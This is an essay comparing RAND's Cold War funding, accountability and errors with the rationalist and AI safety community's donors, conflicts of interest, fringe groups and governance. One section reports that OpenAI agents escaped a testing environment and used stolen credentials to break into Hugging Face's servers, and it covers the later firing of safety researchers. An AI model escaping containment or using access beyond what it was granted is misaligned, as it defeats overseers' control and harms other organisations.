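MIRI has never had a client. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and his wife Sabine paid for its start in 2000. Peter Thiel later gave more than $1 million, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, became a regular donor. The donors received no reports that everyone else couldn't also read. Thiel eventually came to see people who want to stop AI as a danger to progress, and MIRI continued without his support.

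Much larger sums came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Most of their giving to AI safety has gone through Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 but said it had strong reservations about MIRI's research. The next year an outside machine-learning researcher reviewed one of MIRI's papers very favourably, and the foundation gave $3.75 million more. Its four main grants to MIRI, the last in 2020, totalled about $14 million.

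The wider AI safety field receives far more than that. Transformer reports that Coefficient has given more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, or roughly $100 million a year at the time of publication. The recipients include universities, individual researchers and nonprofits, and many have nothing to do with LessWrong. Present-day RAND has itself taken more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy.

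Transformer describes the main donors as a tight circle with strong ties to effective altruism, and says that government agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. It gives no total for the field's funding, so the share represented by the $205 million is unknown. AI companies also pay for a lot of safety research by their own staff, but a new nonprofit that wants to stay independent of them has few places to apply. If Coefficient turns it down, it can try the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money, or one of several smaller funds.

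In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped funding several areas, including the rationalist community. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference centre in Berkeley, lost one of its largest sources of money and asked its readers for about $3 million. Moskovitz and Tuna had not told anyone at LessWrong what to write, and they were entitled to spend their money elsewhere. Still, every other organisation they supported could see that a grant might end for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work.

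### FTX and Anthropic

For most of 2022, Moskovitz and Tuna seemed likely to have a rival as donors. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was an effective altruist who said he had become rich to give his money away. His Future Fund opened that February and had committed about $160 million by September. FTX ran out of money in November, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

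Some grantees never received money they had already planned to spend, and others had to worry about returning what they had received. FTX's bankruptcy estate sought almost $5 million from Lightcone, which eventually settled. RAND's quarrel with the Air Force developed over several years, so RAND had time to look for other clients, whereas the Future Fund's grantees had about a week.

FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, and its bankruptcy estate sold that stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Other funders of AI safety research had invested earlier. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part.

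Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the offering was the largest on record. The price rose 17 per cent on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and many early employees have pledged shares to charity. If shareholders gave 1 per cent of the company to AI safety at that price, they would give about $17.5 billion. Coefficient would need about 175 years to give as much at roughly $100 million a year.

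Such gifts could make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, since hundreds of employees would each choose where to give, but they would also tie much of the field's income to one company. Thomas Terrats wrote in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Fortune, December 2026) that the shares fell below their offer price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45 per cent above it, according to a Fortune article that month on OpenAI's revenue growth. An organisation that tests AI models might refuse payment from Anthropic and still know that its donors would lose money if it published something that alarmed investors.

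### Influence without orders

A patron can change how common a belief appears in a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose half of a hundred researchers think AI might kill everyone, and a donor who shares that fear funds forty of them and ten of the others. If only the funded researchers publish, and each writes the same number of papers, 80% of the papers will come from worried researchers. The papers may all be honest, but someone who counts them will greatly overestimate how many researchers share the fear.

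Sponsors can also shape research by choosing the questions. Jason Matheny, RAND's current president, told ChinaTalk that the sponsor owns the question and RAND owns the results. He estimates that RAND persuades the sponsor to accept a better question perhaps a third of the time. This rule protects researchers from having to write things they don't believe. But the early contract paid RAND to answer questions about air warfare, and an honest answer to "Which bomber should we buy?" doesn't show whether the money would do more good outside the Air Force.

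Donors can also influence the terms in which people discuss a problem. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) describe an example from medicine in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*. Campaigners coined the label "neglected tropical diseases" in the early 2000s for illnesses that received less attention than HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. An effective altruist who was comparing research programmes decided that those three were underfunded too and counted them as neglected. He had no background in tropical disease, but another effective altruist group used his work to justify its ranking of charities. Taillandier and colleagues think effective altruists try to reshape whole fields of expertise in this way. The new definition may well have been better, since malaria kills a great many people whom cheap bed nets could save. But specialists had reason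 to take notice of it whatever its merits, because it could affect where donors gave their money.

People who depend on a patron may also censor themselves. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. A researcher in that position could see that an optimistic paper would take less time, and might avoid writing a pessimistic one even if nobody forbade it.

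Showing that money has changed the course of research is much harder than explaining how it could. Hounshell summarises a long argument among historians about this. Paul Forman claimed in 1985 that military funding had altered the content of American physics, and Stuart Leslie extended the claim in a book about MIT and Stanford. Daniel Kevles and Roger Geiger replied that Leslie had shown only that the universities grew. To prove that military money had distorted research, he would have needed to know what the physicists would have studied without it, and they may just have done more of what they already wanted to do.

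The same objection applies to AI safety. Yudkowsky was worried about AI long before Moskovitz had any money to give, so the donors did not invent the fear. But they probably affected how many people could work on AI safety full time and which approaches grew fastest. Early AI research offers a precedent. James Fleck, whom Hounshell cites, calculated that the American military supplied three-quarters of the money for AI research between 1954 and 1964. The military could bypass ordinary peer review, so it quickly built up a handful of strong centres, including RAND's partnership with what is now Carnegie Mellon University.

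### Arms control and weapons contracts

Benjamin Wilson's book *Strange Stability* is about scientists who took money from one side of an argument while speaking for the other. Matias (2026), in an essay named after the book, retells its most surprising story. In 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published a famous article in *Scientific American* against a planned missile defense system. Their first draft had supported the system, but the magazine's editors steered them towards opposing it. Both men were also earning money from weapons makers at the time. Yet a later generation took them as models of the independent scientist who tells the public the truth.

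Wilson calls the arrangement behind such careers the "doctrine of development without deployment". A scientist could oppose deploying a weapon and still favour research on it, so he could campaign for arms control without threatening his own contracts.

Nathan Matias, who studies technology with the communities it affects, sees the same pattern in AI. He hears technologists argue that only more research on dangerous systems can protect society. He compares the words "safety" and "alignment" with "stability", which Cold War experts could define to suit themselves. When well-funded experts warn of an AI apocalypse, he wonders whether they want to create something like the military-industrial complex that would give them the same job security.

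The comparison fits some people much better than others. Anthropic's leaders say that AI may be catastrophically dangerous and that careful companies should build it, which allows both their research and their income to continue. MIRI wants governments to stop the development of more capable AI, which would leave its own staff with much less to do. Matias doesn't name any AI scientist who has hidden a contract, so his essay offers a reason to look for conflicts of interest but no evidence of how common they are. He wants governments and universities to pay independent people to evaluate AI, and he admits that this is also an argument about who gets money.

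The largest conflicts of interest in AI safety have also been easier to see than Bethe's and Garwin's. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation's announcement disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who also advised the foundation, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works. Anyone who read the announcement could consider the ties it disclosed when judging the grant. But disclosure did not make the decision more independent, and Matias reports Wilson's finding that conflict-of-interest rules could protect the insiders they were meant to restrain.

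### When the money should count

The standard reply to concerns about funding is that an argument is no worse because somebody paid for it. Joe Carlsmith, for example, worked for Open Philanthropy when he estimated the risk from AI, but readers can check each step he published, so knowing who paid his salary adds very little to their assessment.

Funding matters more when people have to take an expert's word. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is serious. An independent expert would warn you 90 per cent of the time if it were serious and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't, so her warning should raise your estimate to 50 per cent. An expert whose job depends on the danger would also warn you 90 per cent of the time if it were serious, but 60 per cent of the time if it weren't. His warning should raise your estimate only to about 14 per cent, even if he sincerely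 believes it.

Outsiders had to rely on RAND for information about Soviet missiles, and RAND's analysts accepted the estimates of their client, the Air Force. High estimates helped the Air Force ask for more bombers and missiles. The analysts worked with Air Force officers every day and believed the estimates without being told to. Their favourable report on Polaris deserved more trust, because the Navy's submarines competed with the Air Force's bombers for money.

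MIRI has gone against its donors' interests more openly. Tallinn has supported it for years and owns part of Anthropic, whose business would collapse if MIRI got the ban it wants. But he shares many of MIRI's fears, so this shows only that he puts them ahead of his investments. A better test is whether grantees will attack a donor's opinions. In December 2021 Yudkowsky published a long, scornful criticism of Open Philanthropy's main report on when transformative AI might arrive, although the foundation was one of MIRI's largest supporters.

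Donors have sometimes paid for disagreement. Two months before it collapsed, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that would substantially change its view of the risk from AI. Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest in 2023, and both first prizes went to sceptical essays. One argued that interest rates showed investors did not expect AI to transform the economy soon. The other rejected a popular argument that human evolution is a reason to expect AI's abilities to leap ahead of its training in good behaviour. A prize can fund a single essay, but a sceptic who wanted to spend ten years on the subject would still need long-term funding.

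Yudkowsky also risked less by quarreling with Open Philanthropy than most grantees would have. Earlier in 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and an anonymous donor had given MIRI cryptocurrency worth about $20 million, enough to fund it for several years. Stanton had hoped to save enough to run RAND for one year.

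## Who could hold each group to account

Accountability here means that someone must explain their conduct to another party who can impose a consequence. A patron who can stop paying can usually get an explanation, but other people may want one just as much and have no way to insist. For example, a Santa Monica resident who disliked RAND's ideas about nuclear war could write to complain, but RAND could throw the letter away without consequence.

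The rationalist community has no legal existence, so the last column of this table covers the organisations and groups connected with it.

| Who could ask | RAND: subject and penalty | Bay Area groups: subject and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Client or donor | Useful work and safe secrets; loss of the contract or of clearances | Use of a grant; no further grants |
| Legislature | Use of public money; hearings, or a ban on funding a subject | Until recently almost nothing; AI companies now face hearings and new laws |
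| Courts | Leaks; prison | Crimes and misuse of charitable funds; prison, damages or removal of directors |
| Press | Anything a reporter could learn without a clearance; embarrassment | Anything members would talk about; embarrassment and lost donors |
| Peers | Errors and bad conduct; loss of a project or a job | Errors and bad conduct; criticism, or exclusion from events |
| Public | Nothing directly; voters could remove only the politicians RAND advised | Nothing directly; readers could object online |

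The Air Force and the government's security officials had by far the most power over RAND. Friedman (1963) reported in *The Rand Corporation and Our Policy Makers*, an article for *The Atlantic*, that RAND's contract made its work subject to formal approval by an advisory group of Air Force officers. RAND's own trustees met twice a year, for two or three days, to ratify general policy. In 1963 they included the presidents of MIT and Westinghouse, both of which did a great deal of defence work. Frank Stanton of CBS was the chairman, and another trustee ran *The Washington Post* and *Newsweek*, so two of the country's most powerful news executives helped to govern an organisation their reporters might have wanted to investigate.

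Congress was slow to scrutinise RAND. General Arnold had signed the original contract without congressional approval or competing bids. By 1962 Frank Collbohm was explaining RAND's history to a House subcommittee on military operations. Its chairman, Chet Holifield, worried that private companies were getting rich from research that taxpayers had funded. He wanted the government to keep the patents on discoveries by nonprofit research organisations, but the House voted down his amendment. The quarrel Friedman describes was about money and had little to do with what RAND studied.

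### The Senate and the surrender study

Congress could also ban spending on a subject, as it did in 1958 after many senators confused a RAND book with another organisation's secret study.

That August the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* printed an article by Thomas Phillips, a retired brigadier general. He reported that the Pentagon had three nonprofit agencies studying whether the United States could survive an all-out nuclear attack and go on fighting. One of them, he wrote, was studying when it would be better to surrender. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, put the article in the Congressional Record as evidence that President Eisenhower had neglected the country's defences.

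Many people assumed the surrender study was *Strategic Surrender*, a new book by Paul Kecskemeti of RAND's social science division. Amrine (1958), in an *Air Force* magazine review also titled *Strategic Surrender*, found that 184 of the book's 258 pages described how France, Italy, Germany and Japan had surrendered in World War II. Kecskemeti argued that a surrender is a bargain in which both sides agree to skip the last round of fighting. Even a beaten country has something to bargain with, because it can still inflict losses in that last round. Germany's final government, for instance, kept fighting in the east while its troops gave up readily in the west, and at least two and a half million Germans escaped the Soviet army's advance. Kecskemeti thought the Allies had been wrong to insist on unconditional surrender.

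Only thirteen pages dealt with the future. In them, Kecskemeti suggested that if a country could destroy its enemy's forces in a single blow, the enemy might surrender without a fight. He did not name the United States or the Soviet Union.

American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (2004) reconstructs the debate from the Congressional Record. Senator Richard Russell of Georgia said he knew of no nation that had won a war after entering it with a plan to surrender. He offered an amendment to a spending bill that would stop the government from paying anyone to study when or how the United States should surrender, and would cut off the salary of any official who commissioned such a study. Senator Styles Bridges wanted any government employee who had taken part in one "promptly discharged", because he thought such studies were a typical Communist technique. Leverett Saltonstall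 tried and failed to bring the discussion back to what the book said. Richard Neuberger asked whether the Senate would also pass a law if a newspaper reported that the president planned to paint the White House green.

Several senators thought the amendment was absurd but were afraid to vote against it because that might look like support for surrender. It passed on 15 August by 88 votes to 2, with six senators absent. Time called the subject "the year's silliest issue". The amendment became law on 27 August, and FindLaw (2024) still listed it as current in January 2024.

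A surrender study did exist, but RAND had not written it. Phillips explained in *More About Strategic Surrender*, a letter that *Air Force* printed in November, that the study belonged to an agency he had not named. A Pentagon official had told the Senate that part of a larger study of all-out war covered the conditions in which either side might be forced to surrender. The historian writing in *American Diplomacy* concludes that there was no government-sponsored surrender study, which is right about Kecskemeti's book but apparently wrong about the Pentagon. RAND also slightly overstated its case when it said that the book nowhere dealt with a hypothetical American surrender. Phillips pointed out that Kecskemeti had written about what the loser of a nuclear war could still offer, and that this applied to the United States as much as to anyone.

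RAND seems to have suffered little. Stanford University Press had published the book, and two months after the vote Amrine was recommending it to Air Force officers at five dollars a copy, although Friedman wrote in 1963 that RAND had suppressed the report because of the outcry. The law may have discouraged later research, but that effect would be hard to trace because a study that nobody proposed leaves no record. Kecskemeti studied how to end a war before the last and most pointless killing, a subject that mattered greatly to the people the senators represented.

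### The Pentagon Papers

The government reacted much more severely in 1971, when it had actually lost secrets. In 1967, Robert McNamara had commissioned a history of American policy in Vietnam, and Daniel Ellsberg was one of several RAND analysts who worked on it. The study filled 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers*, the study's directors marked it "Top Secret—Sensitive", adding "Sensitive", which was not an official classification, to warn readers that disclosure could cause embarrassment.

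Ellsberg photocopied the study in late 1969. He first offered it to members of Congress, including William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, but none of them made it public. *The New York Times* began publishing it on 13 June 1971, and readers learned that several presidents had misled them about the war. The Nixon administration sued to stop publication, but on 30 June the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three.

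The government also prosecuted Ellsberg, who faced up to 115 years in prison, and Tony Russo, who had helped him copy the Pentagon Papers. In May 1973 the judge dismissed the indictment because of government misconduct, so no jury decided whether Ellsberg had committed a crime. Men working for the White House had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, and the FBI could not produce its records of wiretaps that had picked up Ellsberg's conversations. *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (Federal Judicial Center, 2019) includes the dismissal order.

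RAND had to answer to the Defense Supply Agency, which oversaw its security procedures. *Document of the Month* (Colin Williams, 2019), a short article by the agency's historian, describes how the agency sent military officers to collect copies of the Pentagon Papers from RAND's offices in Santa Monica and Washington. Its investigators found that RAND had moved the study to California without telling the agency and had never registered it there, and that Ellsberg had used it for fifteen months on an old clearance and without a need to know. They thought RAND officials had probably known what he was doing. The agency's director used these findings to argue that his own inspectors could not have prevented the leak, so he had a motive to make RAND look bad.

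RAND's new chairman, Newton Minow, blamed the Defense Department instead. The department had announced that it was cancelling RAND's security clearance, which could have closed the organisation. As Minow recalled decades later (Minow, in *Newton Minow recalls what happened to Rand*), he flew to Washington to see David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, and brought greetings from Bill Hewlett, a RAND trustee and co-founder of Packard's company. He then told Packard that he would hold a news conference the next morning to explain that the Defense Department had sent Ellsberg to RAND with a top-secret clearance. Packard consulted a lawyer, said that the order had come directly from the president, and asked for a few days to restore the clearance. Minow cancelled the news conference.

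Minow's threat omitted the fact that Henry Rowen, RAND's president, was Ellsberg's friend and mentor and had brought him back to RAND himself. Rowen had also authorised Ellsberg to work on the history (Grimes, 2015, *Henry S. Rowen, 90, RAND Chief Who Quit in Pentagon Papers Case*). Some of RAND's trustees and military clients already disliked Rowen's expansion into social policy, and the leak ended his presidency. He announced his resignation in November 1971. The penalty did not last, as he then became a professor at Stanford, chaired the council that prepares the government's main intelligence estimates, and returned to the Pentagon as an assistant secretary.

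The episode shows how narrow RAND's obligations were. Investigators asked who had moved the volumes, who had signed for them and whose clearance was out of date. The history described decades of official deception about a war that RAND had helped to study, and no official had the job of asking RAND's analysts what they had known about that. Minow had also saved RAND's clearance through a private conversation between well-connected men. (Packard had once sat on the board of a company that RAND had spun off.)

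### Losing a clearance

Governments need a way to deny careless people access to secrets, but the officials who judge whether someone can be trusted may also dislike his opinions. The most famous American case involved both security concerns and a dispute over policy. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He had associated with Communists and had lied to security officers about one conversation. He had also advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and the hearing examined that advice at length. David Griggs, the first head of RAND's physics department, testified against him, and John von Neumann testified for him. The review board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet but still recommended against clearing him, partly because of his conduct over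 the hydrogen bomb.

Oppenheimer never worked at RAND, but everyone there with a clearance could see what had happened to him. An ordinary contractor had even less protection. William Greene, an engineer and executive at a Navy contractor, lost his clearance in 1953 over alleged Communist associations, partly on evidence from informants he never saw. He lost his job and had to work as a draftsman for far less money. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorised such a procedure, and Eisenhower set up a system of hearings the next year. Until then, a RAND analyst might have had no chance to question his accusers.

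The evidence that dissenters at RAND risked their jobs is much better than the evidence that anyone there lost a clearance for dissent. In a eulogy for Russo in *Nuclear Hero's "Crime" Was Making Us Safer*, Ellsberg said that RAND had fired Russo because of his classified reports on Vietnam. Russo had traced the conflict to social class and exposed widespread torture by South Vietnamese forces, with American involvement. Ellsberg was speaking as a close friend, and RAND may have had other reasons for the firing.

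A second former analyst told his story in a comment on the ChinaTalk interview with RAND's current president. He had joined Ellsberg and others in a public letter calling for immediate withdrawal from Vietnam. He wrote that RAND's leaders then pressed some of the signers to resign. Nobody had to cancel a clearance in either story, because an analyst's access usually ended with his job.

RAND's staff could sometimes call a powerful colleague to account. Leon Goure's first report in favour of bombing in Vietnam was lucrative for RAND. *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia* (Martini, Brigham and colleagues, 2010) notes that RAND's research budget for Vietnam then rose from $100,000 to $1 million almost overnight, with much of the new money coming from the Air Force. Other analysts attacked Goure's methods and conclusions, and he eventually lost control of the project even though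 the client was satisfied with his work. This came too late to affect the early bombing.

Mai Elliott, who had interviewed Vietcong prisoners for RAND, later wrote a history of its work in the Vietnam War at RAND's request. She found that a "file-clearing effort" had destroyed much of the internal correspondence, and she had no clearance to read the papers that were still classified. Historians, the last people who can hold an organisation to account, have therefore had to rely heavily on interviews for this part of RAND's past.

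### A community with nobody in charge

RAND's critics could write to its president, but the rationalist community has no president, membership committee or disciplinary code. Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closest to being its leader. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 article for the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan reports that Yudkowsky has stayed out of community projects, from the first rationalist group house to the organisation that now runs LessWrong. His restraint probably prevented some abuses of power, but it also meant that someone with a complaint about a group house or a summer camp could not expect him to settle it.

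MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) are American charities, so each must have a board of directors and file a yearly return with the tax authorities. Anyone can read the return, which lists the directors, income, spending and senior staff's pay, though public copies usually leave out donors' names. If directors use a charity's money to enrich themselves, the state's attorney general can sue them, and the tax authorities can fine them or withdraw the charity's tax exemption.

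These rules help guard against embezzlement but do little to prevent bad judgment. An official reading MIRI's return could see how much it spent on research but would have no reason to ask whether the research was any good. Directors also tend to choose their own successors, often from people they know. Friends who rent a house together don't have to file anything.

A board may have less power than it thinks. In November 2023 the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Two of the four who removed him had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back as chief executive. Three of the four directors then left the board. They had the legal right to dismiss him, but OpenAI could not run without its staff and investors.

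Journalists have sometimes had more effect. After reporters revealed that OpenAI demanded that departing employees promise not to criticise it, the company dropped the demand. Ellen Huet's 2023 investigation for Bloomberg described sexual harassment and abuse in the Bay Area's rationalist and AI safety circles, and prompted a long argument among members about how to handle complaints. But relations with the press have often been poor. In June 2020 Scott Alexander took down Slate Star Codex because a *New York Times* reporter intended to publish his full name, which he said could harm his psychiatric patients and endanger him. Thousands of readers signed a petition on his behalf. His reasons were serious, but the dispute also showed anyone considering talking to a reporter how unpopular that could be.

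Most criticism of the rationalist community has come from its own members, in public. Belfield, for example, posted his essay *The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report* on a forum read by the people he was criticising. A RAND analyst in 1958 who thought his colleagues were making a historic mistake could write a memo that outsiders might see decades later. But the worst penalty a forum can impose is usually a damaged reputation, which can be serious for someone who wants a grant but doesn't matter to someone who no longer cares what the forum thinks.

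### Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians

Small groups with strange beliefs have repeatedly formed on the edges of the community, and some of them did great harm. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people who had been associated with these groups, including former partners of Brennan's and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. An outsider would have been more detached but would probably have heard less.

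Leverage Research tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers lived together, mostly dated one another, and relied on the organisation for meals, transport and help in a mental health crisis. In some of its research groups, members questioned one another about their motives for many hours at a time. People began to use "demons" as a metaphor for harmful ideas that passed from mind to mind, and some came to believe in demons more or less literally. Eventually, factions within the group were fighting one another with occult rituals.

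Brennan's sources did not blame any single person, but nobody at Leverage had both the knowledge and the will to stop the harm. The research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier ones could not see what was happening in the others. Leverage also disliked firing people and moved them to another group if they were hurting someone or coming to harm themselves. It was a registered nonprofit, but its directors and tax returns did not help.

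Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival. Its leader, Brent Dill, has faced allegations of rape, and Brennan's interviewees described sexual boundary violations and pressure to take drugs. They also said that when a member complained about Dill, he would consult several of the others. If three said he was in the wrong and a fourth agreed with him, he would send only the fourth to talk to the member who had complained. A member with close friends outside the camp could have checked that opinion against theirs.

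The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists named after a blogger called Ziz, have been linked to six violent deaths. According to Brennan, they had adopted an obscure version of decision theory under which they should always escalate when threatened. Other rationalists had argued for years about what a choice reveals to a predictor or a copy, usually through thought experiments about boxes of money, but the Zizians acted on their version. One man allegedly murdered the main witness in a case against several of them, though he seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog.

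The wider community disapproved of these groups, and parts of it acted against them. In 2018, after women published accounts of Dill's behaviour, CFAR banned him from its events and admitted that it had mishandled earlier complaints. In November 2019, Ziz and three others in masks blocked the entrance to the site of a CFAR reunion, and the police arrested them. Another member of the community put up a website to warn people about Ziz's group. Leverage had been unpopular for years before it broke up in 2019, but the fullest account by a former member, Zoe Curzi's, did not appear until October 2021.

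A warning about a group can protect people who have not yet joined, but disapproval can make things worse for those already inside. Brennan reports that Leverage's researchers found it hard to make small talk at rationalist parties because they kept having to justify where they worked. They went to fewer parties and lost touch with people who might have noticed that something was wrong. Brennan therefore advises friends of someone in such a group to keep up ordinary conversation and avoid attacking the group. A community that can only welcome people or avoid them lacks the more moderate option that RAND's managers had, who could remove Goure from a project and keep him on the staff.

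Better supervision might not have been enough. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs themselves had caused the harm, and the man who knew Ziz mainly through her blog had no leader nearby for anyone to restrain. Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher, told Brennan about some rationalists who distrust ordinary experts: "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." Such followers no longer have the usual checks on a bad idea, and nothing has replaced those checks.

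Ten interviews about the worst cases can't show how common such groups are. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people and that their failures make better stories. Most members of the community have never belonged to a group like Leverage, and other houses with equally idealistic members turned out well. Mike Blume, a member of an early rationalist house, was unemployed and depressed when he entered the community. The community helped him learn useful skills and become less depressed, and he now works as a programmer. Brennan found that groups tended to stay healthy when they had a task that could visibly fail, such as writing software or building a dome in the desert.

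### OpenAI and its safety researchers

People who work on AI safety at large companies do have bosses who can fire them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

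OpenAI later fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the information was.

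Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said nobody had given him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three wrote that he had been careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared that what people inside and outside the company had heard about the dismissals was already discouraging open disagreement about safety. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

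Both accounts could be largely true. An employee can break a rule about sensitive information while trying in good faith to help an investigator, and a company can enforce the rule more eagerly when the information is embarrassing. OpenAI also had legitimate reasons to control what METR received, since records of a break-in might contain another company's data or show someone how to repeat it. But OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the breach, chose the penalty and kept the details to itself, so nobody outside could tell whether the company had acted fairly.

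Like RAND's analysts, these researchers relied partly on access to non-public information for their expertise, and their employer could quickly end that access. In other ways they were much better off, because they could criticise OpenAI by name without risking prison and look for work at a rival company or a nonprofit without the government's permission.

They may still have had little legal protection. A California law signed in 2025 forbids the largest AI developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to people inside the company who have the power to act. METR is a private nonprofit, so the law may not protect an employee who tells it too much, even if the company invited METR in. Employees who remember the dismissals may also tell METR's investigators less in future.

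### Who chose them?

Neither Albert Wohlstetter nor Eliezer Yudkowsky was elected. Both worked on dangers that threatened everyone, but most people had never heard of them. Friedman wrote in 1963 that most ordinary Americans thought Rand made typewriters, presumably confusing it with Remington Rand. Europeans had even less say, although a nuclear war might well have begun on their territory. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, complained to Friedman that RAND's analysts expected allies to fit into their calculations, but "Europeans do not see themselves as men on the Rand chessboard."

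Eisenhower raised a similar worry in his farewell address of January 1961, a few minutes after warning about the military-industrial complex. He said that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Matias applies the lesson to AI and suggests that when insiders ask us to trust their special knowledge, we should ask how they got inside and who benefits from what they say.

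Both groups could answer that they gave advice and left the decision to others. A seismologist doesn't need to win an election before warning of an earthquake, because the people she warns remain free to ignore her. On this view, experts need good evidence, and only those who act on it need a mandate.

The answer works only if people can examine the advice and nobody acts on it before they have decided. RAND met these conditions poorly. Elected presidents made the final decisions, but voters and most members of Congress could not read the studies, and the Air Force could adopt a recommendation long before anyone outside knew about it. MIRI does much better. Its case for stopping the development of more powerful AI is public, and it can get what it wants only by persuading governments to pass laws and sign treaties. MIRI has wealthy donors and many of its opponents have wealthier ones, so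 the two sides do not argue on equal terms, but people can still reject MIRI's case.

The answer is weakest for those who believe that AI might kill everyone and build it anyway. They are doing more than giving advice, and people who don't want to take the risk can't opt out. Their usual defence is that less careful companies would build it if they didn't. They may be right about their competitors, but that doesn't mean anyone has consented to the risk.

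Elected politicians can also show poor judgment, as the Senate did in 1958. Belfield advised experts not to give up their power too easily, and his history of the Manhattan Project helps to explain why. In July 1945 seventy of the project's scientists signed a petition asking that the United States use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and that President Truman make the decision himself. The petition never reached him. By then the scientists had already built the bomb, so the government no longer needed their agreement. They would have had more influence if they had made their demands earlier, while the government still depended on their work. Scientists need no mandate to refuse to build a weapon, because refusing imposes nothing on anyone else.

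## What each group got right and wrong

The fair way to judge whether a group was too closed is to compare its mistakes with the views of outsiders who had similar evidence at the time. If the outsiders avoided a mistake or corrected it sooner, the group's habits may be to blame. Mistakes alone don't prove that a group was too closed, because outsiders are often wrong about the same things. RAND's largest mistake was about the number of Soviet missiles, and most of the American government made it too.

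### The missile gap

The missile gap grew out of an earlier scare about bombers. In July 1955 American attachés counted twenty-eight Bisons, a new Soviet bomber, at an air show in Moscow. Air Force intelligence assumed about twice as many existed, and in 1956 the intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. CIA economists then studied photographs of the planes' tail numbers. They found numbers ending in 20 to 24 and in 30 to 34, but none in 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five, not ten, so it was making only about half as many as the Air Force thought.

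The agencies were still arguing about bombers when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap, reprints Kaplan's account of how Air Force intelligence then stopped predicting 500 bombers and started predicting 500 missiles. In November, the agencies jointly forecast in a National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviets could have 500 missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

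There were early signs that the forecast was wrong. By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six test flights of Soviet intercontinental missiles. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told the CIA's director that there had been many more. Convair's engineers had found that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, so six seemed too few to Lanphier if the Soviets were about to have a hundred missiles in service. An investigation found no extra tests, and over the following months the CIA's staff came to believe that their count was right and the forecast was wrong.

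By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that their joint estimate had thirty-six dissenting footnotes. These were their forecasts, with the number of launchers that the CIA later worked out the Soviets really had:

| Date | Air Force | CIA | Army and Navy | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | About 200 | Between the other two | About 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1963 | 700 | 400 | 200 | 91 |

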